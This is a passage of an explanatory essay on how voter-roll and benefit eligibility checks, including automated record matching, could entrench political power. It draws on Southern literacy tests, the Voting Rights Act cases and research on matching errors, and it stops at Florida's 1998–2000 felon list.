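# How automated eligibility decisions could be used to entrench political power

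## How eligibility decisions can affect who holds power

Administrative gatekeeping is the government work of deciding whether a person qualifies for something, such as a place on the voter roll, a welfare payment, a driving licence or permission to practise medicine. An official checks an application against the rules and the records, then accepts or refuses it. Every state does this, and most of it has nothing to do with party politics. But these decisions determine who can vote and affect who has the income and standing to take part in public life, so a government could in principle use them to weaken its opponents.

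Software now does much of the work of deciding who is eligible. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, uses the term automated decision-making for tasks that a machine performs to augment or replace human decisions. Eduardo Albrecht, in the IPI Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025), finds such systems in welfare, policing and border control, largely out of public view. Often the software only flags people who may be ineligible, without refusing them. It does this through record matching, which compares entries in two databases to decide whether they describe the same person. For example, it might flag a voter whose name and date of birth also appear in a register of deaths. What happens next depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence. A flagged voter who never opens the agency's letter stays on the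 roll if the agency has that duty, but is removed if the voter has it.

A wrongful exclusion occurs when an office removes or refuses someone who is eligible. Wrongful exclusions from a voter roll directly help a party if its rivals lose more votes than it does. Wrongly denying people benefits, licences or jobs can affect politics indirectly. These people can still vote but may have less money, time or confidence for politics, and neighbours who see what happened may become more cautious about politics themselves. Entrenchment is an advantage in holding power that makes itself harder to reverse through later elections. A single tilted election leads to entrenchment only if the winners use their position to maintain the tilt, for example by appointing the people who run the database and hear the appeals.

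### Error, disparate impact, partisan intent and electoral effect

Arguments about voter rolls and benefit checks often treat four different findings as one. The simplest is error. Investigators measure it by sampling excluded people and using birth records, passports or home visits to check how many were eligible. The share of removals that were wrong is easy to confuse with the share of eligible voters who were wrongly removed, and the effect on an election depends on the second. If an office removes 100 people from a roll of 200,000, and 90 of them were eligible, then 90% of its removals were wrong, but it has excluded fewer than one in 2,000 eligible voters.

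A rule has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike on paper but affects one group much more heavily than others. Showing this requires comparing the share of each group's eligible members who were excluded, because a large group will account for many of the exclusions even if the rule affects all groups equally. Partisan intent concerns what the people behind a rule meant to do. Evidence for it can come from correspondence, testimony and the order of events, or from a decision to keep the rule after its designers had learned which party it hurt. An electoral effect is the difference between the actual result and the result without the exclusions. Estimating it requires the number of excluded people and their likely turnout and votes.

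A party can openly defend a rule for its partisan advantage even when the rule has almost no effect on the vote, as happened in Arizona. The state used to reject the entire ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct, including the vote for president. When the rule was challenged in court, a lawyer for the Republican National Committee argued that changing it would put Republicans "at a competitive disadvantage". In *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, the political scientists Grimmer and Hersh (2024) estimate that rejecting 3,800 ballots gave Republicans a net gain of fewer than 200 votes, in a state whose presidential margin in 2016 exceeded 90,000. Given the sampling error in the partisanship estimates, it is not clear that either party gained at all.

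A policy can have a disparate impact on Black voters and still slightly help the party most of them support. Grimmer and Hersh used 2020 survey data to estimate the effects of a hypothetical policy that cut turnout by ten percentage points among Americans with lower incomes and no bachelor's degree. The Black share of the electorate would fall from 10.9 to 10.3 percent. The Republican share of the vote would also fall, from 46.8 to 46.5 percent, because the affected group as a whole leaned Republican.

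Party control of an office does not prove partisan administration. In much of the United States, elected party politicians run elections. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2023) compared similar counties under Democratic and Republican clerks and found similar turnout, policies and results. The study could not rule out small effects that could tip a close race.

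### The arithmetic of a changed result

How large must wrongful exclusion be before it changes a winner? With two parties, A and B, a simple formula gives the answer:

**Net votes gained by A = turnout × roll × (B's share × B's wrongful exclusion rate − A's share × A's wrongful exclusion rate)**

A party's share is the fraction of the electorate that supports it, and its exclusion rate is the fraction of those supporters whom the office wrongly removes from the roll. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Its main assumption is that the excluded people would have voted at the average rate. It also assumes that nobody is restored to the roll before polling day and that the exclusions do not change how anyone else behaves.

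In a hypothetical district with 200,000 registered voters and 60 percent turnout, party B wins 51 percent of the 120,000 votes and party A wins 49 percent, so B leads by 2,400. If the election office wrongly excludes 5 percent of B's voters and 1 percent of A's, B loses 3,060 votes, A loses 588, and A wins by 72. If the office makes the same number of mistakes but excludes 3.04 percent of each party's voters, B still wins by about 2,327.

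Few officials know how individuals vote, and courts would soon strike down a rule that named a party. But a rule can use a proxy, which is a permitted criterion, such as a spelling or an address, that correlates with a group or party. Suppose B leads A by 2,400 votes among 120,000 voters, and the criterion picks out a quarter of those voters, 80 percent of whom support B. Excluding 8 percent of that group removes 1,920 votes for B and 480 for A, which cuts B's lead by 1,440. Excluding about 13.3 percent would erase the lead.

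| Illustrative case | Votes lost in all | Net gain to A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful exclusion | 0 | 0 | B by 2,400 |
| 5% of B's supporters, 1% of A's | 3,648 | 2,472 | A by 72 |
| 3.04% of both | 3,648 | 73 | B by 2,327 |
| 8% of the proxy group | 2,400 | 1,440 | B by 960 |
| About 13.3% of the proxy group | 4,000 | 2,400 | Tie |

A proxy is imprecise, so it also excludes some voters who support the party it benefits, which makes the rule look even-handed. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) describes an example from Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election. President Robert Mugabe's government required urban residents, many of whom strongly opposed him, to show proof of residency before they could register. The usual proof was a utility bill, which thousands of people didn't have because they lodged with relatives or friends, or lived without electricity and running water.

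The result depends heavily on the assumption about turnout. In the 5-and-1-percent case, A wins only if at least about 58 percent of the excluded people would have voted. People excluded by eligibility checks may well vote at a lower rate. In the survey data that Grimmer and Hersh use, 47 percent of renters voted in 2020, compared with 68 percent of everyone else, and renters' addresses often go out of date. Their most extreme example is people with felony convictions, only about 10 percent of whom vote after regaining the right. At that rate, A's net gain shrinks from 2,472 votes to 412, and B keeps the seat comfortably.

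It seems safer to assume that other people's behaviour stays the same. A common argument is that voting restrictions have little effect because they anger the other side into voting. Grimmer and Hersh tested a generous version of this argument on Arizona in 2020, supposing that a restriction led campaigns to contact more Hispanic voters in person. The extra contact would have produced about 1,300 more votes, some of them Republican, in a state that Joe Biden won by just under 10,500.

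Grimmer and Hersh conclude that contemporary American election laws rarely decide who wins. In their example, a law targets a group that makes up 4 percent of the electorate and is 60 percent Democratic, and lowers its turnout by three points. Among a million eligible voters, the Republicans gain 240 votes. This is a serious objection to alarm about every new form or deadline. The illustration above is drastic by comparison, because an 8 percent exclusion rate cuts the proxy group's turnout by 4.8 points, more than most of the laws they review. But an identification rule deters only some of the people it affects, whereas a person who is removed from the roll cannot vote unless someone corrects the deletion in time. The rules that Grimmer and Hersh do regard as dangerous target a large and politically uniform group and strongly reduce its turnout, as literacy tests did in the American South.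 The deletions before the 2026 election in the Indian state of West Bengal can be judged by whether they had these features.

### When small exclusions accumulate

An exclusion too small to matter at one election might matter after several, if the people affected stay off the roll. The deciding quantity is the restoration rate, the share of wrongly excluded people who regain their status within a given period, here before the next election:

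**Next stock = (1 − restoration rate) × present stock + new exclusions**

These numbers are again only an illustration. If each election adds new wrongful exclusions equal to 0.3% of the roll, and half of those already excluded get back on between elections, the total wrongly excluded goes from 0.3% to 0.45% to 0.525% and levels off at 0.6%, where restorations offset new exclusions. If nobody gets back on, the total reaches 1.5% after five elections and keeps rising. In general, the total levels off at the new exclusions per election divided by the share of excluded people who get back on between elections.

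In the district of 200,000, a stock of 1.5 points is 3,000 people, or 1,800 votes at average turnout. If four in five of those voters support B, party A makes a net gain of 1,080 votes, less than half of what it needs. At this pace, B's lead would last until the twelfth election even with no restoration, so slow accumulation is a threat mainly where margins are thin.

In the model, a governing party could attract the least attention by making it harder for excluded people to get back on. Suppose it leaves the exclusion rule alone but closes some hearing offices or shortens the time for appeals, so that 10 percent of excluded people get back on instead of 50. The stock would then approach 3 points instead of 0.6. A party that owed its win to exclusions would be in a position to make these changes, and this feedback would turn an electoral advantage into entrenchment.

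Two further assumptions of the model are that every round hurts the same party and that deaths, moves and new registrations do not dilute the stock. Past changes in election rules give some reason to doubt the first. Until 2013, federal law required a number of mostly Southern states and counties to obtain preclearance, which is an outside authority's approval before a new election rule takes effect. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Shelby County v. Holder*, and many of these states then tightened their rules in several ways at once. Grimmer and Hersh estimate that turnout there rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.9. That range is wide enough to hide a change that would matter in a close state, but there is no sign of the steady one-sided loss assumed in the model.

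### Administrative burden and the indirect route

The burdens of dealing with the state, as well as formal refusals, keep eligible people out of public programmes. The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan study these burdens in *Administrative Burden* (2018). An earlier article, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey's *Administrative Burden* (2014), sorts them into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, renewals) and psychological costs such as stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy. American public pensions reach nearly everyone entitled to them, while food stamps, which go only to people who can prove a low income, reached about two-thirds. Someone who gives up halfway through a form never receives a refusal, so a count of wrongful exclusions will miss them.

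Administrative burdens also have legitimate uses, as Moynihan and colleagues stress, since a programme for the poor has to check who is poor. But people with less money and education tend to find the same form harder, and *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) treats burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. Burdens are also a convenient tool that attracts little attention, which Herd and Moynihan attribute to "opacity, controllability, and neutrality". Outsiders seldom notice the length of a form, administrators can change it themselves, and the change passes for a technical matter. Moynihan and colleagues studied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, under three Wisconsin governors and found that the burden on applicants changed with each governor's political philosophy.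 This is evidence of deliberate choice about a programme, but not that anybody was targeting the other party's voters.

Meredith Dost's *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* (2025) provides the best evidence that making welfare benefits harder to get affects elections. Dost scored how hard each state made it to enrol in Medicaid and renew coverage between 2010 and 2020, when the Affordable Care Act forced every state to simplify its procedures, though to different degrees. Dost compared changes in this burden with changes in county turnout, controlling for the difficulty of voting, and found that moving from the lowest burden to the highest lowered turnout by 1.14 percentage points. People who lose the benefit may have fewer resources for politics. They may also learn that government does not listen to them, and pass that lesson on to family and friends. Dost did not test which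 of these explanations was right.

An effect of that size could matter in a close race. In the invented district, 1.14 points is 2,280 votes if the roll is taken as the whole eligible population. If the people who stayed at home had favoured B by four to one, their absence would improve A's margin by 1,368 votes. At a more realistic three to two, it would improve by 456. But the 1.14-point figure compares the extremes of the national range, and county data cannot show who stayed at home.

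Cutting benefits can also reduce support for the politicians responsible. In 2005 Tennessee's Democratic governor, Phil Bredesen, ended Medicaid coverage for about 170,000 adults. Kogan's *The Politics of Welfare Retrenchment* (2022) compared counties that lost more coverage with counties that lost less. For each percentage point of the local population that lost coverage, Bredesen's share of the vote at the next election fell by 1.1 to 1.8 points, though he still won. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kogan describes the results for that race in an earlier study of the same cuts, Haselswerdt and Michener's *Disenrolled* (2019), as ambiguous, and found no effect on the next governor's race in Missouri, which made similar cuts.

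A government that uses the indirect route may find that burdens inconspicuous enough to escape punishment discourage few people beyond those they hit directly. Tennessee's cuts were public, and Bredesen's opponent used them in television advertisements. Refusal letters sent to one household at a time after a database check give an opponent much less to work with. But Dost argues that a programme affects turnout beyond its own recipients only when people can see it and trace it to the government.

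### Gradual exclusion and democratic backsliding

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when the state weakens or dismantles the institutions that sustain a democracy. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, observes that coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while slower methods have persisted or spread. In one of these, executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through votes and decrees that are legal in form. Another, strategic election manipulation, gives one side an advantage well before polling day, and Bermeo lists "hampering voter registration" among its techniques. Partisan use of a voter-roll check would be an example of this. Putting loyalists in charge of the registry or the appeals body would be closer to aggrandizement.

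Varol calls the legal side of the same development "stealth authoritarianism", meaning that incumbents protect themselves with laws that also exist in healthy democracies when open repression is not a practical option. The term describes practices, not types of regime, so it can apply in the United States as well as in Zimbabwe. Varol grants that preventing fraud is an important interest, and that fraud can itself entrench a government. Because this kind of manipulation looks like ordinary administration, a suspicious observer can mistake any ordinary administration for manipulation. Bermeo notes that a bad purpose is also hard to prove, because established democracies routinely change their election laws.

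Moving slowly also helps the incumbent by limiting resistance. Bermeo notes that voter-registration procedures may seem too arcane to bring crowds into the street, and that piecemeal changes tend to meet piecemeal resistance. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman similarly argue from sixteen cases that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions".

Gradual change is also easier to undo than a coup, as long as some real competition survives. Bermeo's example was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, but in 2017 a pro-government constituent assembly took over the legislature's powers. Still, incumbents sometimes lose elections that they have tilted. The political scientist Javier Corrales, in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, calls such contests "incredibly rigged" but often competitive,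 and regards the demoralisation of the opposition as the greater obstacle. The margin formula leaves out that effect. Voters who believe the roll is rigged may stay home even though their names are still on it.

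## Literacy tests and registrars in the American South, 1890–1965

Eligibility rules helped keep one party in power in the American South for generations. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. For some years afterward, Black men in the South, most of them former slaves, voted in large numbers, overwhelmingly for the Republican Party. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) gives 1876 turnout rates among eligible Black men of 75 percent in Louisiana and 78 percent in South Carolina. The Democratic Party, which elite Southern whites controlled, used violence and fraud to help win back the state governments in the 1870s, but its hold was not secure. Republican and independent candidates still took between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s. From 1890, Democrats wrote new rules about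 who qualified to vote, which did not mention race because of the Fifteenth Amendment.

### Rules that did not mention race

Mississippi acted first, adopting a new constitution in 1890. Henry Williams, the Black defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), told the courts that the state had about 190,000 Black voters and 69,000 white voters under its earlier laws. He also said that only one of the 134 delegates who wrote the constitution was Black, and that they put it into force without a popular vote.

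One of the new requirements was a poll tax, a fixed charge on each voter. Naidu notes that it never exceeded two dollars. But sharecroppers, who farmed a landlord's fields for part of the crop, had little cash. The tax was often due six to nine months before the election, and some states also demanded any unpaid tax from every earlier year. Mississippi did not let officials seize property to collect the tax, so it seems to have served more to hinder voting than to raise revenue.

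A literacy test required an applicant to read, and in some states to write, a passage of the state or federal constitution. Seven Southern states adopted such tests from 1890 onwards. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that in each of these states, more than two-thirds of Black adults were illiterate in 1890, compared with less than a quarter of white adults.

A strict literacy test would have lost the Democrats many white votes, so the states added other ways to qualify. An understanding clause let a man who could not read qualify by explaining a passage that the registrar read aloud. Senator Ben Tillman told South Carolina's convention of 1895 that this was "just simply showing partiality". A grandfather clause exempted men who could have voted before a certain date, and their descendants. Louisiana's clause of 1898 set the date at 1 January 1867, the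 year before the state first allowed Black men to vote. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes Alabama's version, which accepted war veterans (including Confederates), their descendants, and men of "good character" who understood the duties of citizenship.

Mississippi's constitutional convention used residence, tax receipts and criminal records as proxies for race, and the state Supreme Court was frank about the method. Because the federal Constitution kept the convention from discriminating against Black people as a race, the judges wrote, "the convention discriminates against its characteristics". They described these characteristics, which included owning no land and moving house often, in racist terms. The convention chose the disqualifying crimes the same way, barring men from voting for theft, arson and bigamy but not for murder. The judges associated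 "furtive offences" with Black criminals and "robust crimes" with white ones.

### One registration attempt in Mississippi

A Black tenant farmer who wanted to vote in Mississippi in November 1892 had to register again even if he had registered before, because the state constitution required it of everyone. He must have lived in the state for two years and in his election district for one, so a tenant who had moved to a farm in another district the winter before could not vote. He also had to have paid, by 1 February, all the taxes he owed for the previous two years. Dates and receipts largely settled whether he met these requirements, so an official had little to decide.

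The registrar's discretion began with the oath. The farmer swore that he met the requirements and would truthfully answer all questions about his "antecedents" that bore on his right to vote, and the registrar decided which questions those were. A deliberately false answer was perjury, itself a disqualifying crime.

The farmer next had to be able to read "any section" of the constitution, a wording that let the registrar choose the section. If he could not read, he could still qualify by understanding a section read to him or by giving a "reasonable interpretation" of it. No rule defined what was reasonable. A registrar could give a white neighbour one short sentence and the farmer a long clause on taxation, then accept the neighbour's answer and reject the farmer's.

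The farmer bore the burden of proof at every stage. Even after he registered, he had to produce "satisfactory evidence" on election day that he had paid his taxes, and polling place managers could question him again under oath about all his qualifications.

Louisiana's "interpretation test," adopted in 1921, gave registrars wide discretion. In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court found that registrars decided whether the test was oral or written, how long and difficult the passage was, and which answer was correct. Registrars failed Black applicants far better educated than themselves.

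### Measured effects on registration, turnout and results

Before Louisiana adopted its 1898 constitution, about 44 percent of the state's registered voters were Black. The share fell to 4 percent afterwards, according to EBSCO's *Voter suppression in the United States*, and never exceeded 1 percent between 1921 and 1944. White registration also fell by 40 percent in the two years after 1898 because many poor whites did not use the grandfather clause, according to Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*.

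The rules may not have caused the whole decline. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the laws mostly confirmed an exclusion that had already happened. The historian J. Morgan Kousser disagreed in 1974, and Naidu's study partly tested which of them was right. Naidu compared changes in turnout and the Democratic vote between 1870 and 1920 in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state line. These counties had similar land, labour markets and racial attitudes, but one state often passed a poll tax or literacy test years before the other.

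| Election | Fall in turnout per law | Rise in Democratic vote share per law |
|---|---|---|
| President | 8–12% | 0.6% |
| Congress | 10–15% | 1.4% |
| Governor | 20–22% | 5–7% |

In presidential elections, the paired counties showed no difference in turnout trend before a law passed, and turnout dropped sharply immediately afterwards. As a check, Naidu also paired border counties with neighbours in their own state and found no effect. These results are good evidence for Kousser's side, but they don't rule out the effects of other state laws passed at the same time. Because states tended to adopt both the poll tax and the literacy test, the separate estimates for each are unstable.

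Turnout fell much more than the Democratic share rose. According to Naidu, this is most likely because some of the people who stopped voting had not been Republicans. The laws certainly kept poor whites from voting too. In the margin formula, some of the losses on each side cancelled out. But a gain of several percent in elections for governor was still valuable to the Democrats, whose opponents had been winning up to half the vote.

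The laws may also have strengthened their own effect over time. Naidu estimates that the number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent after disenfranchisement, with no significant change in white schools. Worse schools would leave fewer Black adults able to pass a literacy test, which would be a clear case of entrenchment, but Naidu did not test whether this happened.

In *Suppressing Black Votes* (2021), the political scientists Luke Keele, William Cubbison and Ismail White compared Louisiana parishes (the state's counties) where registrars enforced the interpretation test, mostly between 1955 and 1965, with parishes where they did not. PoliSciData reports that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used the test, while white registration changed little. Democracy Docket, a voting-rights news site sympathetic to the Democrats, puts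 the falls at over 30 percent for Black registration and 2.5 percent for white registration.

The parishes that enforced the test had larger Black populations than those that did not. But Black registration in the enforcing parishes rose by 30 percent after 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down the test and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. A permanent difference between parishes could not explain both the fall and the recovery. The recovery is weaker evidence than the fall, because the act changed more than the test. A count from the federal government's lawsuit also shows a fall in 21 parishes that used the test, from 25,361 registered Black voters to 10,351, while white registration rose.

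### Why one device followed another

An all-white grand jury in Mississippi indicted Henry Williams for murder. Jurors had to be qualified voters, so Williams argued that the state's voting rules had unlawfully kept Black men off the jury. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in 1898. It held that the rules did not discriminate in their wording and that Williams had not shown that officials applied them unfairly, "only that evil was possible under them".

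The justices contrasted this with *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), in which San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to all but one of the non-Chinese applicants. To match that evidence, a Black Mississippian would have needed a record of how registrars treated hundreds of applicants of each race, but registrars made each decision in a conversation at a counter.

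In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Jackson Giles sued on behalf of more than five thousand Black residents of Montgomery County, Alabama, asking for a court order to register them to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, refused. He reasoned that if the registration scheme was a fraud, as Giles said, the Court could not join in it by adding his name to the list. And if the white population intended to stop Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper" would not defeat them. Holmes left open a claim for damages but said any other relief had to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the federal government. The legal scholar Pildes calls the ruling the "one decisive turning point" in the history of anti-democracy in American constitutional law.

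The first successful challenge came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guinn v. United States* (1915), a criminal case against Oklahoma election officers. Oklahoma's 1910 amendment required voters to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution, but exempted men who could vote on 1 January 1866 or lived abroad at that time, and their descendants. Gillman and colleagues report that 57 of the 55,684 Black Oklahomans in 1900 would have qualified for the exemption. The justices found no reason for the date except to avoid the Fifteenth Amendment, but they did not object to a literacy test on its own.

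After the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, the state's legislature passed a new registration law within months. The 1916 law automatically kept on the rolls everyone who had voted in 1914, when the grandfather clause was in force. Everyone else had twelve days to register, from 30 April to 11 May, with a short extension for the sick and the absent. Eligible people who missed this window lost the vote for life. Officials turned away a Black citizen named Lane in 1934. He sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

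Louisiana replaced its grandfather clause with the interpretation test in 1921, but registrars rarely used it for decades because the Democratic primary, which admitted only whites, effectively decided the state's elections. After the Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944, the Black share of registered voters rose from 0.2 percent to about 15 percent by March 1956. The legislature then set up what became known as the Segregation Committee. The committee and the allied Citizens Councils trained registrars to keep whites in control and challenged the registrations of Black voters already on the rolls. Thousands of Black voters but almost no whites lost their registration. Registrars in at least 21 parishes began using the interpretation test, which the Supreme Court called "not a test, but a trap" when it struck it down in 1965.

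| Rule | Start | What ended it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's grandfather clause | 1910 | *Guinn*, 1915 | 5 |
| Louisiana's grandfather clause | 1898 | *Guinn*, 1915 | 17 |
| Oklahoma's twelve-day window | 1916 | *Lane*, 1939 | 23 |
| Louisiana's interpretation test | 1921 | *Louisiana v. United States*, 1965 | 44 |
| Mississippi's reading or understanding test | 1892 | Voting Rights Act, 1965 | 73 |

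After a court struck down a rule, the legislature could write another. The list of voters produced under the old rule remained, so a new rule could favour the people already on it, as Oklahoma's did. A ruling against one state also did little to restrain others. The Supreme Court affirmed a decision against a similar Alabama test in *Schnell v. Davis* in 1949, several years before most of the Louisiana registrars began to apply theirs. Every case took years, and the elections that excluded voters missed in the meantime could not be rerun.

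### The Voting Rights Act

The civil-rights acts of 1957, 1960 and 1964 relied on lawsuits and barely raised Black registration. The suits were slow and laborious, and officials who lost often evaded the court order or switched to another way of keeping Black voters off the rolls.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 used a formula to decide where its strictest provisions applied, so nobody had to prove in court what local officials had intended. The act defined a "test or device" as any literacy, educational or character requirement, or a requirement that another voter vouch for the applicant. The formula covered a state or county if it had such a test on 1 November 1964 and either fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted in that year's presidential election. It missed places that discriminated by other means, but the Supreme Court accepted this in *Katzenbach*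 because Congress could deal with the worst areas first.

In the places it covered, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and similar voting requirements, and it allowed federal examiners to list qualified voters. New voting rules there needed federal approval, known as preclearance. A state could submit a rule to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., to declare that the rule was not racially discriminatory. To end its coverage, a state had to show the same court that it had not used a discriminatory test for five years.

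These provisions placed the burden of proof on the government that wanted the rule, and the rule could not take effect during a dispute. Eisenberg (1986) stresses that the Court in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* accepted that Congress could "shift the advantage of time" from the perpetrators to the victims. The economic historian Gavin Wright writes that Black registration in the targeted areas jumped "almost overnight".

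### *Shelby County* and *Callais*

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula because Congress had not updated it with registration and turnout data from after the early 1970s. The Court said Congress could write a new formula, but Congress did not do so in the following decade. The preclearance requirement is still in the statute, but no formula determines which jurisdictions it covers.

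This left Section 2, which applies nationwide and requires challengers to sue. As Just Security explains, Congress amended it in 1982 to forbid practices that result in less opportunity for minority voters, even if they were not intended to discriminate. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed it sharply in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district to comply with Section 2, and the Court held that the district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

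Under the new standard, a map violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a challenger's alternative map must achieve the state's own lawful goals, including partisan ones, without using race as a criterion. Evidence that Black and white citizens vote differently must also control for party. If either race or politics could explain the district, the challenger loses.

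In his majority opinion, Justice Samuel Alito gave several reasons for the change, including that Black turnout in the South now matches or exceeds that of other voters, and that a party could use Section 2 to win seats where race and party are closely correlated. A state can now defend a district map by citing a partisan motive. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a state "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander".

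*Callais* concerned electoral maps, and its effect on registration rules is less certain. But the Court reasoned that any law enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment must focus on intentional discrimination, and judges could apply that reasoning to a voter-roll check. A challenger who could show only a disparate impact would then have a much weaker case.

Some states changed their maps at once. Louisiana postponed its primaries for the House of Representatives so that the legislature could remove a Black-majority district. A column in News From The States (2026) reports that the state discarded 45,000 absentee ballots.

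The right to sue has also shrunk. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an appeals ruling that private citizens in seven states cannot sue to enforce Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act (NPR, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool to protect minority voters ...*, 2026). Section 208 lets voters who are disabled or cannot read choose someone to help them vote.

### Registrars' discretion and the case for fixed rules

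In the 1940s and 1950s, a Mississippi clerk named Luther Cox asked Black applicants how many bubbles are in a bar of soap, and then rejected them. AAIHS's *Local Authority in the Future of Voting Rights* argues that the question hardly mattered, because his power came from his authority over registration. This suggests that people like Cox were the problem, and that a test with the same questions and marking for everyone would have restrained them.

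In 1898, some of Louisiana's leaders saw the danger of letting officials decide who could vote. The governor praised the grandfather clause as more "upright and manly" than leaving the decision to them, and a convention delegate warned that a registrar's arbitrary power would be practically beyond the reach of the courts. The delegate was largely right, since judges could see the bias of a grandfather clause by reading it, but the case against the interpretation test needed evidence from 21 parishes.

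Fixed rules also serve their makers less well than discretion does. A literacy test without exemptions would have removed many white Democrats from the rolls, and Louisiana lost a large part of its white registration even with the grandfather clause. With discretion, registrars could pass white applicants who would otherwise have failed. By the 1950s, registrars were also failing highly educated Black applicants who would have been registered if the tests had been marked uniformly.

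Fixed rules could also do great harm. The poll tax left officials little to decide, and Naidu's separate estimates, though tentative, link it to lower turnout more clearly than they do the literacy test. In 1890, even an honestly marked reading test would have excluded more than two-thirds of Black adults in the seven states that adopted one.

In 1962, while the federal lawsuit was under way, Louisiana introduced a highly mechanical test. Each applicant drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six multiple-choice questions correctly. But people already on the rolls did not have to take it. Registrars in the 21 parishes had admitted whites on easy terms while turning Black applicants away, so even a fair test for new applicants would have preserved the imbalance.

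Congress suspended literacy tests in the covered states for the same reason, since it considered making everyone register again too harsh. In *Louisiana v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld an order that postponed the card test in those parishes for people who had been old enough to register under the old test, unless a parish re-registered all its voters. The order also required monthly registration reports so that the judges could check whether the discrimination had stopped.

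## Computer matching of American voter rolls, 1998–2021

Southern registrars judged applicants one at a time, but since the late 1990s American election offices have also used computers to compare whole voter rolls with other government records. The rolls need regular upkeep because about 10 percent of Americans move each year and don't have to tell the election office, while other voters die or lose the vote after a criminal conviction. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) report in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* that as many as one in eight registrations may no longer be valid.

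People disagree about what to call this work. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) describes how some advocacy groups equate removing registrations with disenfranchisement and call it purging, while others call the lists "dirty". But many removals are correct, and an outdated entry does not mean that someone voted fraudulently.

### How record matching works

No single identity number links American voter records across states, so a matching program compares the fields that two databases share, usually first name, last name and date of birth, and sometimes the last four digits of a Social Security number. A strict rule requires every field to agree exactly, so it misses matches when, for example, a clerk has typed "Jon" for "John". A loose rule tolerates some differences and finds more of the right people, but it also matches records that belong to different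 people.

Suppose 10,000 of the million people on a roll have died. A loose matching rule that finds 95 percent of the dead and wrongly flags 1 percent of the living produces 9,500 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones. Most of its flags are wrong, even though it correctly leaves 99 percent of living voters unflagged. A strict rule that finds 80 percent of the dead and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the living produces only 495 wrong flags, but it leaves 2,000 dead people on the roll instead of 500.

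Even an exact match on name and birth date can be a coincidence. Suppose two states each have 500 voters called Maria Garcia, all different people, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years, or 18,262 days. There are 250,000 ways to pair a voter in one state with a voter in the other:

**Expected chance matches = 500 × 500 ÷ 18,262 ≈ 14**

With 1,000 Maria Garcias in each state, there would be about 55 coincidental matches. Real birth dates are less evenly spread, which produces more coincidences. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be close in age. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) also found that voters named June were often born in June, and that voters named Josefina were often born on 19 March, their name day.

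Goel and colleagues used this arithmetic to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, they counted the pairs of vote records with the same birthday and subtracted the pairs that chance would produce:

**Estimated double voters = (matching pairs − expected chance pairs) ÷ (1 − chance that two people share a birthday)**

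For example, 600 voters with the same name and birth year form 179,700 possible pairs, and about 492 of these would share a birthday by chance. If the records contained 500 matching pairs, the estimate would be about eight double voters.

In their main sample of 104 million vote records, Goel and colleagues found 763,133 matching pairs but estimated only about 21,700 double votes. Scaled to the whole country, that is about one in 4,000 votes. The true figure may be lower, because clerks sometimes record a vote under the wrong name. In a sample of Philadelphia precincts, the electronic file showed a vote for 1 percent of the registrations that had none in the paper poll book. If that error rate held nationwide, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000, and a rate of 1.3 percent would account for nearly all the apparent double votes.

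### Florida's felon list, 1998–2000

Florida permanently barred people with felony convictions from voting unless they obtained clemency. After a fraud scandal in Miami's 1997 mayoral election, which included votes cast in the names of dead people, the legislature required the state to hire a private company to find ineligible voters. The contractor, later called DBT Online, compared the voter roll with criminal, death and clemency records.

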